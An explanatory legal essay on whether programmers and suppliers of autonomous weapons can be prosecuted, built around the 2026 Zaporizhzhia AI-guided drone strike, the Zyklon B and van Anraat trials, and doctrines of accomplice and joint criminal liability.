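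Suppose the specification calls for a drone that hunts military vehicles in towns for an hour after losing its radio link. Tests show that the model sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers, and nobody can predict where it will do so. The engineer reads the results and releases the model anyway, and the company ships the drone. The prosecutor would have documents supporting every part of the charge. But if the engineer trained the model for a drone that required human approval, and a manager later removed that requirement without telling anyone, the manager would be the one to prosecute.

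In a large company, knowledge is often scattered. One team trains the model, another tests the drone and a third negotiates with the army, so perhaps nobody has the full picture. Under the British Act, people accused of possessing a chemical weapon can defend themselves by proving that they had no reason to suspect what it was. The Act gives developers no such defence, presumably because people who design a chemical weapon know what they are designing. A programmer who trains one component of a drone might not know what they are helping to build, so a clause on neglect by company officers would matter more for software than for nerve gas. It would give directors a reason to make sure that somebody compared the test results with the specification.

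### Can anyone judge control before the weapon is used?

The main objection to the imagined statute is that control depends on who uses a weapon, how and where. The drone, for example, is controllable over open sea but not over a city, and a well-trained crew may manage a system that would overwhelm a tired one. If the objection is right, no court could decide from a design alone that a weapon was beyond human control, and a careful engineer could not know in advance whether the work was a crime.

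Human Rights Watch's proposed ban covers weapons that lack meaningful human control "by their nature", such as complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms would make their effects unpredictable or inexplicable. The ban would exclude weapons that are dangerous only because somebody misuses them, but the proposal does not specify how a court should recognise a weapon that is uncontrollable by nature.

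Earlier treaties offer a more practical answer, which is to define a banned weapon by its design. The mine treaty covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Human Rights Watch notes that it excludes mines that a soldier sets off by remote command. The two kinds may contain the same explosive, but they differ in the trigger, which an inspector can examine in the factory. The states that joined the treaty banned the design even though an army could have argued that a mine's danger depends on whether soldiers lay it in a fenced and guarded field or on a footpath.

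The cluster munitions treaty uses an even more detailed test. It exempts a weapon that releases fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy or deactivate itself. A manufacturer can check all of this before selling the weapon. A submunition's ability to find its own target helps the weapon qualify for the exemption, because the drafters were worried about explosives scattered over a wide area and duds left on the ground.

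Even the bans on chemical and biological weapons rest partly on a judgement about control. Human Rights Watch quotes a 1969 report by the UN secretary-general, which found that control over such agents in the air is possible "only to the extent that the meteorological situation can be predicted". Gas is easier to control on a still day than in a changing wind, but states banned the weapons altogether rather than let commanders judge when conditions were suitable.

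These precedents show that a law can apply a test of human control at the design stage, at least for simple features. A statute could require an abort command, a limit on the duration and area of an attack, and a record of what the weapon did, and it would be easy to prove that a manufacturer had left one of these out. Test results can also show whether the weapon stops at its boundary and how it behaves when it loses contact. A company that sells a drone to an army fighting in cities cannot plausibly claim that it did not foresee the drone's use there.

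The objection still applies to more complicated weapons. A mine's trigger works much the same way everywhere, whereas a targeting model may perform well on a test range and badly among smoke, decoys and damaged buildings. A weapon with every required feature could still be uncontrollable if one operator has to supervise fifty of them and has two seconds to stop each attack. Buyers can alter the software, and the manufacturer may update it after the sale.

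Governments already judge new weapons in advance through legal reviews. But a reviewer can approve a drone for use at sea and forbid its use in towns, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether the engineer is guilty. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the crime narrow. It should cover making a weapon that lacks a required safeguard or that no realistic user could control, and releasing a weapon despite having reason to believe it is uncontrollable in the use it is being sold for.

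Licensing could deal with many of the remaining cases. Under Germany's Act, anyone who manufactures a war weapon without a permit already faces one to five years in prison, even if the weapon is lawful. A permit for an autonomous drone could specify the targets, places and durations for which the manufacturer had tested it, and require a new permit after any major software change. An engineer who knowingly removed the drone's time limit could be prosecuted for breaching the permit, and the court would not have to decide how much human control is enough.

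## Could the programmers of a drone that killed three civilians be prosecuted?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. No treaty makes it a crime to build an uncontrollable drone, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge the drone's programmers would probably turn to the law on war crimes. The most direct charge would be that the programmers committed a war crime themselves, rather than helped someone else commit one.

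### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest account is Kramer's *New York Times* report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), which relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once close, it selected its exact target on its own, most likely the propane tanks, which its software was trained to recognise. It never reached them and, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station.

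The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. If that is right, the drone had no radio link to its operators that jamming could have cut.

Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones, which cost a few hundred dollars each and probably made the targeting decisions. Ukrainian officials said the one from the Zaporizhzhia attack was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of targets it would attack. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. It does not sell the product in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. According to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly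 Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Nvidia told Gizmodo that it cannot track its products after a sale.

All of this comes from the Ukrainian side, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack. The modules that reporters photographed came from two other drones, which had failed to explode. The first accounts also differed slightly from later ones. A same-day Ukrainian report, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026), gave two dead and nine injured, and quoted the regional governor as saying that the drone had struck the gas station's grounds and damaged cars there.

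If the Ukrainian account is correct, the drone was an autonomous weapon because its software selected which object to hit, though people made a large part of the decision by choosing the gas station. In earlier Russian and Ukrainian drones, software took over only for the "last mile", after a pilot had selected the target.

The target also sets this case apart from the usual examples in the legal literature, in which a machine mistakes civilians for soldiers. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city on pumps and propane tanks at gas stations and on military recruitment centres. According to Ukraine, the tests began in May. So the software may have correctly identified a target its programmers had trained it to attack, and failed only to reach it.

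The published accounts do not name the programmers. One Ukrainian expert, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

### The possible charges and courts

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), the international lawyer Paola Gaeta explains that this is a crime of conduct, so a prosecutor has to prove the attack but not that it killed anybody. The war crimes she lists for wars between states also include attacks on civilian objects and attacks on military targets that cause excessive harm to civilians.

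The Zaporizhzhia strike may be best described as an attack on a civilian object, since the operators seem to have aimed at the fuel tanks rather than the people beside them. If the station served ordinary motorists, the tanks were civilian objects, and it would not matter to this charge that the drone hit a wall instead. If Russia could show that Ukrainian military vehicles refuelled there, the tanks might have been a lawful target. The prosecutor would then have to show that the attackers knew the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

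The International Criminal Court can try crimes committed in Ukraine, whatever the suspect's nationality. In June 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for the Russian general Valery Gerasimov on charges of war crimes against Ukrainian civilians, according to Ukraine's Security Service. But the court cannot hold a trial without the accused, and Russia is very unlikely to hand over its drone engineers. Ukraine can charge suspects in their absence, and Euromaidan Press' *Not only Putin* notes that its courts can then proceed if the person later falls into Ukrainian hands or another country makes an arrest.

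Ukraine has already charged both users and makers of Russian drones, but with different crimes. The SSU accuses drone crews who hunted people through the streets of Kherson of war crimes. Ukrinform's *Russian commander notified in absentia of suspicion over orders to strike* reports the same kind of charge against a commander who ordered Geran-2 drones sent to preset coordinates at energy facilities. Whoever sent the Zaporizhzhia drone to its preset target, a gas station, is in a similar position.

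Aleksandr Zakharov, by contrast, owns the company that makes the Lancet attack drone and is its chief designer. The SSU accuses him of aiding and abetting an aggressive war. An Iranian general whose company supplied engines for Shahed drones faces the same charge, which the SSU says can carry a life sentence.

A charge of aiding aggression is convenient for prosecutors because they need not connect the designer to any particular attack on civilians. For the same reason, the charge does not depend on whether anyone could control the weapon. It would cover the maker of a drone that a pilot steered throughout but not makers on the defending side, even though Ukraine has tested self-targeting drones in Crimea. The Rome Statute also limits the crime of aggression to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, which an ordinary programmer cannot do.

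### What the programmer has to know

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the treaty provides otherwise. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists, such as a target's civilian status, or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

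A programmer who was told that the drone would hunt for propane tanks at working gas stations, and trained it to do so, could meet this test. Saying that the aim was only to try out the software would not help. But a programmer who believed the army wanted to destroy fuel depots near the front, and merely suspected that it might also attack gas stations, may have been reckless, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk.

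The legal blog Rethinking SLIC concludes that recklessness is not enough for criminal liability under the Rome Statute, and that programmers are probably not liable unless they deliberately designed the machine to violate the laws of war. It gives the example of a weapon that keeps learning in the field and comes to mistake a group of civilians for combatants, which neither the programmer nor the commander intended. The International Criminal Court's appeals judges also set a high standard in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, describing the required foresight of consequences as "virtual certainty".

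Bo (2024) writes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that it is still debated whether recklessness is enough for war crimes. She has a practical reason to want it to be enough, since programmers seldom set out to kill civilians. A law that requires intent would therefore rule out their responsibility in most of the cases people expect.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, uses a wider standard. It covers certain attacks committed "wilfully" that cause death or serious injury. Crootof (2016) explains in *War torts* that "wilfully" can mean either with intent or recklessly, depending on the violation. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required intent for the attack itself. But Gaeta reports that the judges seem to have accepted recklessness about whether the people attacked were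 civilians, meaning it was enough that the attacker should have been aware that they were.

Unlike the Rome Statute, the Protocol requires that somebody died or was seriously injured, and the three deaths would meet that requirement. Both countries belong to the Protocol, so a Ukrainian court could apply it and might convict a programmer whom the International Criminal Court would have to acquit. A merely negligent programmer, who never thought about the gas stations but should have, would not be guilty of a war crime in either court.

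Crootof thinks nobody can or should be criminally liable for what an autonomous weapon does if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, is less willing to accept that result. It concedes that many wrongs by human attackers also go unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. It also questions whether anyone can neatly compare human and autonomous warfare, since autonomous weapons are part of larger systems in which people and software prepare attacks together. Crootof is right that prison is the wrong response to an honest mistake, but that is no reason to acquit a programmer who saw the danger and carried on.

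### Bo's test for programmers

Even after proving the required mental element, a prosecutor must connect the programmers' work to the attack. The usual first test is whether the harm would have happened but for what the accused did. The drone could not have picked out a propane tank without its software, so the programmers easily meet this test. But the test also covers the reseller who supplied the Nvidia module and anyone who drew boxes around tanks in the training images.

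Bo looks for a narrower test of causation. One option comes from the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes. For crimes of recklessness and negligence, it requires the harm to fall within the risk that the accused knew or should have known about. Under some German theories, the accused must have created or increased an unlawful risk of the kind the law was meant to prevent. She also draws on the idea, from writing about international crimes, that people are responsible for dangers that their activity creates and that they have the power to avoid.

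From these, Bo builds a test with two conditions. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk that led to the harm, and preventing that risk must have been one of the programmer's "functional obligations", roughly the duties that go with the job. If both hold, she treats the programmer as having had control over what the weapon did, and this control provides the causal link between the code and the attack.

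This is also Bo's account of what meaningful human control requires of programmers. Earlier writers had argued that at least one person involved in designing or using an autonomous system must be able to understand its possible effects. Bo turns that into a requirement that someone be able to foresee the risk, so that the person in control can be held responsible. In her view, a programmer's control begins during programming and continues while the weapon is in use, when the programmer's decisions take effect.

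The condition about job duties stops liability from spreading to everyone who worked on the drone. An engineer who wrote the landing code is not responsible for the choice of targets. But the condition also lets a company reduce its programmers' liability by defining their jobs narrowly. In discussing self-driving cars, Bo places the display and controls outside the programmers' duties, even though a confusing screen may be why a driver fails to intervene. If a weapons company made nobody responsible for checking what happens near bystanders, its programmers might not have had a duty under her test to prevent the three deaths.

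### Three possible reasons for the crash

Nobody has published a technical explanation of why the drone hit the wall. The navigation software may have been badly designed or poorly trained, or something may have happened that its makers could not foresee.

Bo's test gives its clearest result when a drone crashes because its navigation software was badly designed. She regards navigation as the easier part of programming a drone, because the drone only has to avoid obstacles, while deciding when to use force involves much more uncertainty. Anyone who writes navigation software for flights over a city can foresee that buildings will be in the way, and avoiding them is plainly part of the job. A programmer who wrote a hopeless avoidance routine would therefore have had control, in Bo's sense, over the crash.

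Yet it would be strange to convict someone because a drone failed to reach a civilian gas station. Had the software worked, the drone would have dived at the propane tanks and might well have killed more people. A prosecutor should focus on the decision to make it attack such tanks at a place where motorists stop, apparently without any check for people nearby. That decision carried an obvious risk of killing bystanders. Whether a programmer was responsible for preventing those deaths depends on who chose the tanks as a target and who could have refused or added a safeguard.

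Liability for poor training is harder to assess. If Kushnikov is right that the drone learned in virtual reality, it may have seen too few simulated walls, or the walls may have looked too clean. Bo lists missing data, mistaken data and differences between training and reality among the causes of misidentified targets. If an outside contractor labelled the images wrongly and the programmers could not have known, she would consider whether someone else was responsible. She also assumes that programmers do not yet understand the reliability of data and machine learning well enough to owe a general duty of care over it.

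That assumption seems too generous to a team that was testing its drones on a city in 2026. Developers who train a system in simulation know that they still have to check whether it works elsewhere. If they skip real tests, or run them on inhabited streets, they can foresee the risk even if they cannot foresee the exact error. If drones had been hitting buildings in attacks since May, a programmer who released the same software in July would also find it difficult to call the crash a surprise.

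A prosecutor would still have to show that this information reached the programmers. The drones had no antennas to transmit what went wrong, so the team would have depended on reconnaissance, Ukrainian news reports or whatever the army passed on.

The programmers' best defence would be that the surroundings changed in a way they could not have foreseen. Enemies jam signals, feed false data to navigation systems, disguise targets and change their tactics. Bo would not hold a programmer responsible for the results unless the programmer could have foreseen that kind of interference and protected the weapon against it. Gunfire that damaged the drone on its final approach might support this defence, as might a net that defenders had put up that morning.

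An ordinary building is not a surprising obstacle, because it stays in place and the drone carried terrain images for navigation. It is also unsurprising that people were at a gas station during the day. Even a good excuse for the crash would not excuse sending the drone there, so under Bo's test the choice of target links the programmers to the deaths more strongly than the failed manoeuvre does.

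### Programming before the war

A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. This requirement can protect programmers, who may finish their work years before anyone fires the weapon. Rethinking SLIC, drawing on the work of the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, concludes that designing the weapon before the war would not meet this requirement. Gaeta agrees in principle, since programmers usually work in peacetime and not for a particular conflict.

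McFarland and McCormack also supply part of the argument for holding developers responsible. According to Bo, they think developers can control a weapon's specific actions and effects as well as its general range of behaviour. The more of a weapon's behaviour developers settle in advance, the stronger the reason to examine their responsibility, but the earlier they settle it, the less the law on war crimes applies to them.

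Bo argues that programmers may write or upgrade the software during a conflict, which is certainly true of modern drones. She also argues that their control continues after they finish programming, since their decisions take effect on the battlefield. This second argument seems weaker. The decisions of someone who designed a landmine in peacetime also take effect years later, but the design work still happened in peacetime. It would be safer to require that the programmer worked on the weapon during the conflict, or at least with that conflict in mind.

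A defence based on timing would probably fail for the Zaporizhzhia programmers. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, and the tests in the city began more than four years later. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Molniya, the type of drone used in the attack, as a product of rapid experimentation by civilian engineers that Russia scaled up after it proved itself in battle. The terrain images on the module are further evidence that somebody prepared it for this war. The defence might still protect the developer of an older component, such as a general image-recognition model that the team adapted.

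### Whose attack was it?

Gaeta has a more basic objection to treating programmers as perpetrators. She argues that when an autonomous weapon strikes, the user is always the one who performs the act, even if the weapon hits something the user did not intend.

Gaeta argues in part that the weapon itself cannot commit a crime. A few scholars define an act so broadly that any physical movement counts, including a robot moving its arm. The traditional theory requires a bodily movement that the person wills, or a willed failure to move. Under another theory, an act depends on whether conduct has an impact in the social sphere, and artificial intelligence does not yet have enough social standing for its movements to count as its own acts. Gaeta treats the attack as the act of the person who used the weapon. Like the CCW's guiding principle on machines, this stops an operator from blaming the drone,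 but it leaves the programmer as someone who made a tool for another person's attack.

Gaeta cites other scholars who also deny that a machine can be guilty but regard programmers and developers as the "real" drivers of what the system does, because its behaviour originates in the algorithm they created. She also notes a difference in wording that could help a prosecutor. "Launching" or "making" an attack seems to refer only to the actual use of violence, but "directing" one, the Rome Statute's term, seems to include every step in deciding on it. A programmer who decides that a drone will look for propane tanks and dive at them arguably takes one of those steps, although Gaeta does not draw that conclusion.

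Joint commission offers a firmer basis for prosecution. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime together, and the court does not require each of them to physically carry out the attack. Rethinking SLIC explains that they need a common plan and that the accused must make an essential contribution to it. The accused must also know that the contribution is essential and at least be aware that the plan will lead to the crime in the ordinary course of events.

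Suppose a programmer agreed with army officers to test the drone on working gas stations and then supplied the software that made the test possible. The programmer could be guilty along with the officers, even if Gaeta is right that the user physically carried out the attack. Programmers who delivered the software without joining any such plan would be at most accomplices. A prosecutor could not easily argue that they committed the crime through the drone, because the rule on committing a crime through another requires the other to be a person.

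The programmer of an experimental weapon may also be much more directly involved in its launch than these theories assume. Bo notes that programmers may have to update an autonomous weapon or change its target settings before or during an operation. An engineer who loaded the images for the route to this gas station, or switched the target list to propane tanks that morning, would have been preparing a specific attack and might count as a user of the weapon as well as its maker.

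### What a duty to build for control would change

A legal duty to build controllable weapons would help a prosecutor most in proving causation. Criminal law generally punishes people for failing to prevent harm only if they had a legal duty to prevent it. With such a duty in place, a programmer's failure to include a way to break off an attack could count as a cause of the deaths. The duty would also define the functional obligations Bo describes, so a company could no longer avoid them by leaving safety out of everyone's job description.

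The prosecutor would still have to show that the missing feature would have saved the victims. An abort command probably would not have saved those in Zaporizhzhia, because the operators deliberately sent the drone to the gas station and there is no sign that they wanted to call it back. Software that turned the drone away whenever it detected people near the target might have saved them, if the army had agreed to leave it switched on. A duty to design weapons for human control helps most when the user is trying to obey the law and the weapon's design makes that difficult.

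The duty would also make it easier to prove carelessness. At present, lawyers would have to argue about how much testing a reasonable drone programmer does. If the law required tests in realistic surroundings and a limit on where the drone could strike, a court could compare the programmer's work with those requirements. A programmer who knew of the danger and ignored them would give the court good evidence of recklessness, which might be enough for a war crime under Additional Protocol I. Plain carelessness would still not be a war crime.

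A requirement of meaningful human control would do little to help prove intent. A programmer may knowingly build a drone with no abort command and sincerely believe that the army will use it only against armoured vehicles in open country. That would breach the duty to build for control, but it would not show that the programmer was aware that anyone would attack civilians. A programmer could also meet every technical requirement and still help plan an attack on a gas station. The main benefit would be indirect, because a law that required test reports and records of design decisions would leave documents showing what the programmer knew. A programmer who had signed a report that the drone dives at tanks with people standing beside them would find it hard to deny knowing of that risk.

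Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Gaeta suggests that if this obligation also applied personally to the people involved, a serious failure to carry it out could make them criminally responsible. She presents this as a possibility that still needs examination, and the text of Article 36 addresses only states.

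As with a national law against building uncontrollable weapons, prosecutors would not need to prove that the programmer intended to harm civilians, worked during the war or took part in the launch. The same weakness would also appear in a case like Zaporizhzhia, where the main problem may have been the choice of target. A competent reviewer could have approved the drone for attacks on isolated military fuel depots, and the army could still have sent it to the gas station.

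## When a supplier becomes an accomplice: the Zyklon B trial and after

No court seems to have tried a weapons programmer as an accomplice to a war crime, but courts have convicted people who sold chemicals or weapons to governments that used them to commit atrocities. In the two best-known cases, the goods, like much AI software, also had peaceful uses.

### The trial of Bruno Tesch

Bruno Tesch owned Tesch and Stabenow, a Hamburg pest-control firm that sold Zyklon B, a preparation of prussic acid for killing lice and other vermin. The firm's customers included the SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. According to the official law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, the prosecution accused them of supplying gas used to kill Allied nationals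 in the camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

Tesch's firm took orders for Zyklon B, and the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to the customer. But in *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch swore that his firm had the sole right to supply the gas east of the Elbe, an area that included Auschwitz. The prosecution said that by early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons a month.

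The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told it to be sure that the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch and Stabenow had supplied that gas, and that the accused had known it was for killing people. Tesch's lawyer suggested that the SS might have bought its gas elsewhere, but the main dispute was about what the three men knew.

The most damaging witness was a former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm. He testified that in 1942 he had read a travel report in which Tesch described a meeting with leading members of the German army. They had told Tesch that burying the growing numbers of Jews who had been shot was unhygienic, and that they proposed to use prussic acid instead. Tesch had recommended releasing the gas in a closed space, as was done to exterminate vermin, and had offered to train SS men. A former stenographer said Tesch had told her that the gas was being used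 on human beings, and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied both accounts.

Weinbacher's lawyer argued that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so even the murder of a million people would not have made the orders look unusual. Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses could be a war crime only if the material was necessarily intended to kill people. The court convicted Tesch without giving reasons, but the verdict is hard to reconcile with his lawyer's argument. A supplier who knows what a particular customer is doing with a product cannot rely on other customers' innocent uses as a defence.

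The case against Weinbacher was weaker, because no document or conversation showed that he knew. The judge advocate said the prosecution relied on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm". Weinbacher ran the business while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and could read the books and the travel reports. His commission on the profits also gave him a reason to follow sales. The court convicted him too, apparently inferring knowledge from his position. A director of a drone company who could read every test report might face the same inference.

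Drosihn, the technician, had inspected delousing chambers in several camps and said he had reported seeing things there that were contrary to human dignity. But he had no part in the firm's sales. The judge advocate asked whether he could have influenced or prevented the supply of gas to Auschwitz, and advised that if he could not, knowing about its use would not make him guilty. The court acquitted him.

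This helps a junior engineer who has no say in the sale and learns that a customer is misusing a weapon. It helps less if the engineer wrote the targeting software, because Drosihn's own work contributed little or nothing to the killings. The British court focused on influence over the supply, and a programmer can influence what the company supplies without deciding who buys it.

Tesch's lawyer pleaded for a lighter sentence, arguing that the SS had put Tesch under enormous pressure and would have achieved its aims without him. The plea failed, and a British hangman executed Tesch and Weinbacher at Hameln on 16 May 1946, as Executed Today's *Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, Zyklon B manufacturers* (2017) recounts. The commentary in the law report treats the case as a clear example of the rule that the laws of war apply to civilians, including businesspeople, who help others violate them.

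### Frans van Anraat's chemicals

Frans van Anraat was a Dutch businessman who sold Iraq thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. He bought more than 1,100 tons of it in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and supplied it through companies in several countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010). Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Iraqi Kurds. In March 1988 a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of people.

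Dutch law punishes people who deliberately provide the opportunity, means or information for a crime. In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced van Anraat to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, prosecutors had not proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. His knowledge had to match the crime charged, so knowing that he was helping with gas attacks was not enough to convict him of complicity in genocide.

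The appeal court raised van Anraat's sentence to 17 years in 2007. It reasoned that other suppliers had pulled out under international pressure and that from 1985 Iraq depended entirely on him for thiodiglycol. He made twenty shipments, and the judges concluded that he had acted only for profit. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007) quotes the phrase "driven by naked greed". According to the abstract of *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, the evidence showed he knew that Iraq could and would use the resulting weapons against its enemies.

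The Dutch Supreme Court upheld Van Anraat's conviction in 2009. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that the judges saw evidence of intent in his remaining Iraq's supplier after Halabja, and cut his sentence by six months because he had waited so long for trial. A civil court later ordered him to pay sixteen victims €25,000 each, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages*, an account by the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

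The presiding judge at the first trial said that van Anraat could not argue "that this would have happened even without his contribution", according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. A component supplier therefore gains little by showing that a competitor would have taken the order. The appeal court warned companies that trade in weapons or their raw materials that without "increased vigilance" they could become involved in the most serious crimes. A supplier that ignores warnings about a customer will find it harder to claim ignorance, though the court did not say that carelessness alone would make a company guilty.

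### What an accomplice has to know or want

Tesch and van Anraat both knew what their customers were doing, and neither court required proof that they wanted anyone to die. International judges have since disagreed about whether knowledge is enough to make a supplier an accomplice.

Under most of the case law of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a person is an accomplice if they give help that has a substantial effect on a crime and know that they are helping it. They need not share the criminal's aim. Nor must they know exactly which crime will follow, if they are aware that one of several crimes will probably be committed and one of them is.

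Some of the tribunal's judges required more. In the 1999 appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb politician, they described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" to assisting a particular crime. The phrase attracted little attention until February 2013, when appeals judges relied on it to acquit Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of staff of the Yugoslav army. He had sent soldiers and weapons to the Bosnian Serb army while it was besieging Sarajevo, and a trial court had sentenced him to 27 years. The appeals judges found that he had supported that army's general war effort, but that the prosecution had not proved he directed the help at its crimes.

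That ruling would protect most arms manufacturers, since they also support a customer's general war effort, but other judges soon rejected it. In September 2013 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to require specific direction and upheld a 50-year sentence for Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, who had armed Sierra Leonean rebels. In January 2014 another panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal also rejected the requirement, in the case of the Serbian politician Nikola Šainović. The later panels had the better argument. The requirements of substantial effect and knowledge already exclude suppliers with only a remote connection to a crime, and requiring specific direction would excuse someone who knowingly armed murderers as long as the murderers were also fighting a war.

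The Rome Statute words its rule on accomplices differently, covering anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. A trader who sells only for profit might escape this rule. In a 2016 judgment about bribed witnesses, however, trial judges at the International Criminal Court held that the purpose has to relate to the help, not to the crime. On that reading, a trader who deliberately helps with a massacre cannot avoid guilt merely by being indifferent to the victims.

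Another provision of the Statute may be more useful against suppliers. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, either to further the group's criminal activity or "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". Someone who knows what the group is planning can therefore be guilty without wanting it to succeed. In 2014 the court convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga under this provision, partly because he had helped supply weapons to fighters who massacred villagers at Bogoro.

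The judges have required the contribution to be significant. In 2011, in the case of the Rwandan rebel official Callixte Mbarushimana, they observed that without this threshold the rule could cover every landlord, grocer or taxpayer who contributed anything to a criminal group. It could also cover companies that sell email services or office software to a criminal army.

National courts may go further. In its 2017 *Kouwenhoven* judgment, the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch applied the Dutch concept of "conditional intent", which people have if they knowingly accept a considerable chance that something will happen. The court sentenced Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch timber merchant who had supplied weapons to Taylor's government, to 19 years for complicity in war crimes and breaches of an arms embargo.

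### A developer who knows the error rate

Suppose a developer sells an army a targeting model for an autonomous drone. Tests show that, in towns, one in five vehicles the model marks as military is civilian. The developer does not want any unlawful killing and tells the army about the results, but delivers the model anyway.

The error rate does not by itself make the developer an accomplice, because an accomplice needs somebody else's crime. It predicts mistakes, and a commander who makes an honest mistake usually commits no war crime. But a commander who knows the figure and sends the drone into a crowded town may be guilty of an indiscriminate attack. If so, the tests lead to different results:

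| Test | What the prosecutor must prove | Is the developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Substantial help, and awareness that it will assist a probable crime | Yes, if the developer knew how the commander was likely to use the drone |
| Specific direction | Help aimed at the crime, not at the war effort in general | Probably not, since the model also has lawful uses |
| Rome Statute, purpose | Help given in order to facilitate the crime | Almost certainly not |
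| Rome Statute, common purpose | A significant, intentional contribution, with knowledge that a group intends the crime | Only if the developer knew of a plan for such attacks |
| Dutch conditional intent | Knowing acceptance of a considerable chance of the crime | Quite possibly, if the army had made similar attacks before |

The result is too favourable to a dishonest developer. If the developer hides the test results, the commander may launch the drone in good faith and commit no crime, which leaves no crime for the developer to be an accomplice to. The prosecutor could argue that the developer committed the crime through the deceived commander, but would have to prove that the developer personally had the mental element. A developer who wanted no civilian deaths may well lack it. A duty to disclose test results, with its own penalty, would deal with this case better than the law on accomplices.

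The developer's position changes once the drone is in use. Van Anraat kept trading after the world had learned of gas attacks, and a company that ships an update after reading reports of drones hitting buses is doing something comparable. Software companies usually stay in contact with their customers for years, so they have more chances than a chemicals dealer to learn what is happening and to stop.

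### Winter's proposal

Winter (2021) proposes a different route in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that software developers will gain influence over attacks as soldiers and commanders lose it, and that criminal responsibility should shift with it. He doubts that accomplice liability can achieve this, because a developer is very unlikely to direct any work specifically at a particular war crime, as the phrase from the Tadić appeal would require.

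He turns instead to joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal developed from trials after the Second World War. It makes members of a group responsible for crimes committed under a common plan. Its extended form also covers crimes outside the plan that a member could foresee. For example, a politician who joins a plan to expel people from a town at gunpoint can be guilty of murder if a militiaman shoots one of them dead.

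Winter divides the extended form into five components:

1. The accused and the person who commits the crime share a common criminal purpose.
2. Somebody in the group commits a crime outside that purpose.
3. This further crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the purpose.
4. The accused knew that the further crime was possible.
5. The accused acted to further the common purpose, in a way that was at least significant.

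The fourth component would appeal to a prosecutor because it requires developers to be aware only of a possibility, not of a probability or a certainty. The fifth also helps, because ordinary lawful work such as writing code can count as a contribution.

Winter would have courts presume that programmers inside the armed forces can foresee violations and that ordinary commercial programmers cannot. For defence contractors, he would have no presumption either way. He also distinguishes developers by the function they work on. Somebody who writes software to recognise uniforms will know its weaknesses, whereas somebody who writes fuel-monitoring code may not even know that it will end up in a weapon. He proposes that weapons carry recorders and that states and companies keep lists of everyone who contributed, to help prove who did what.

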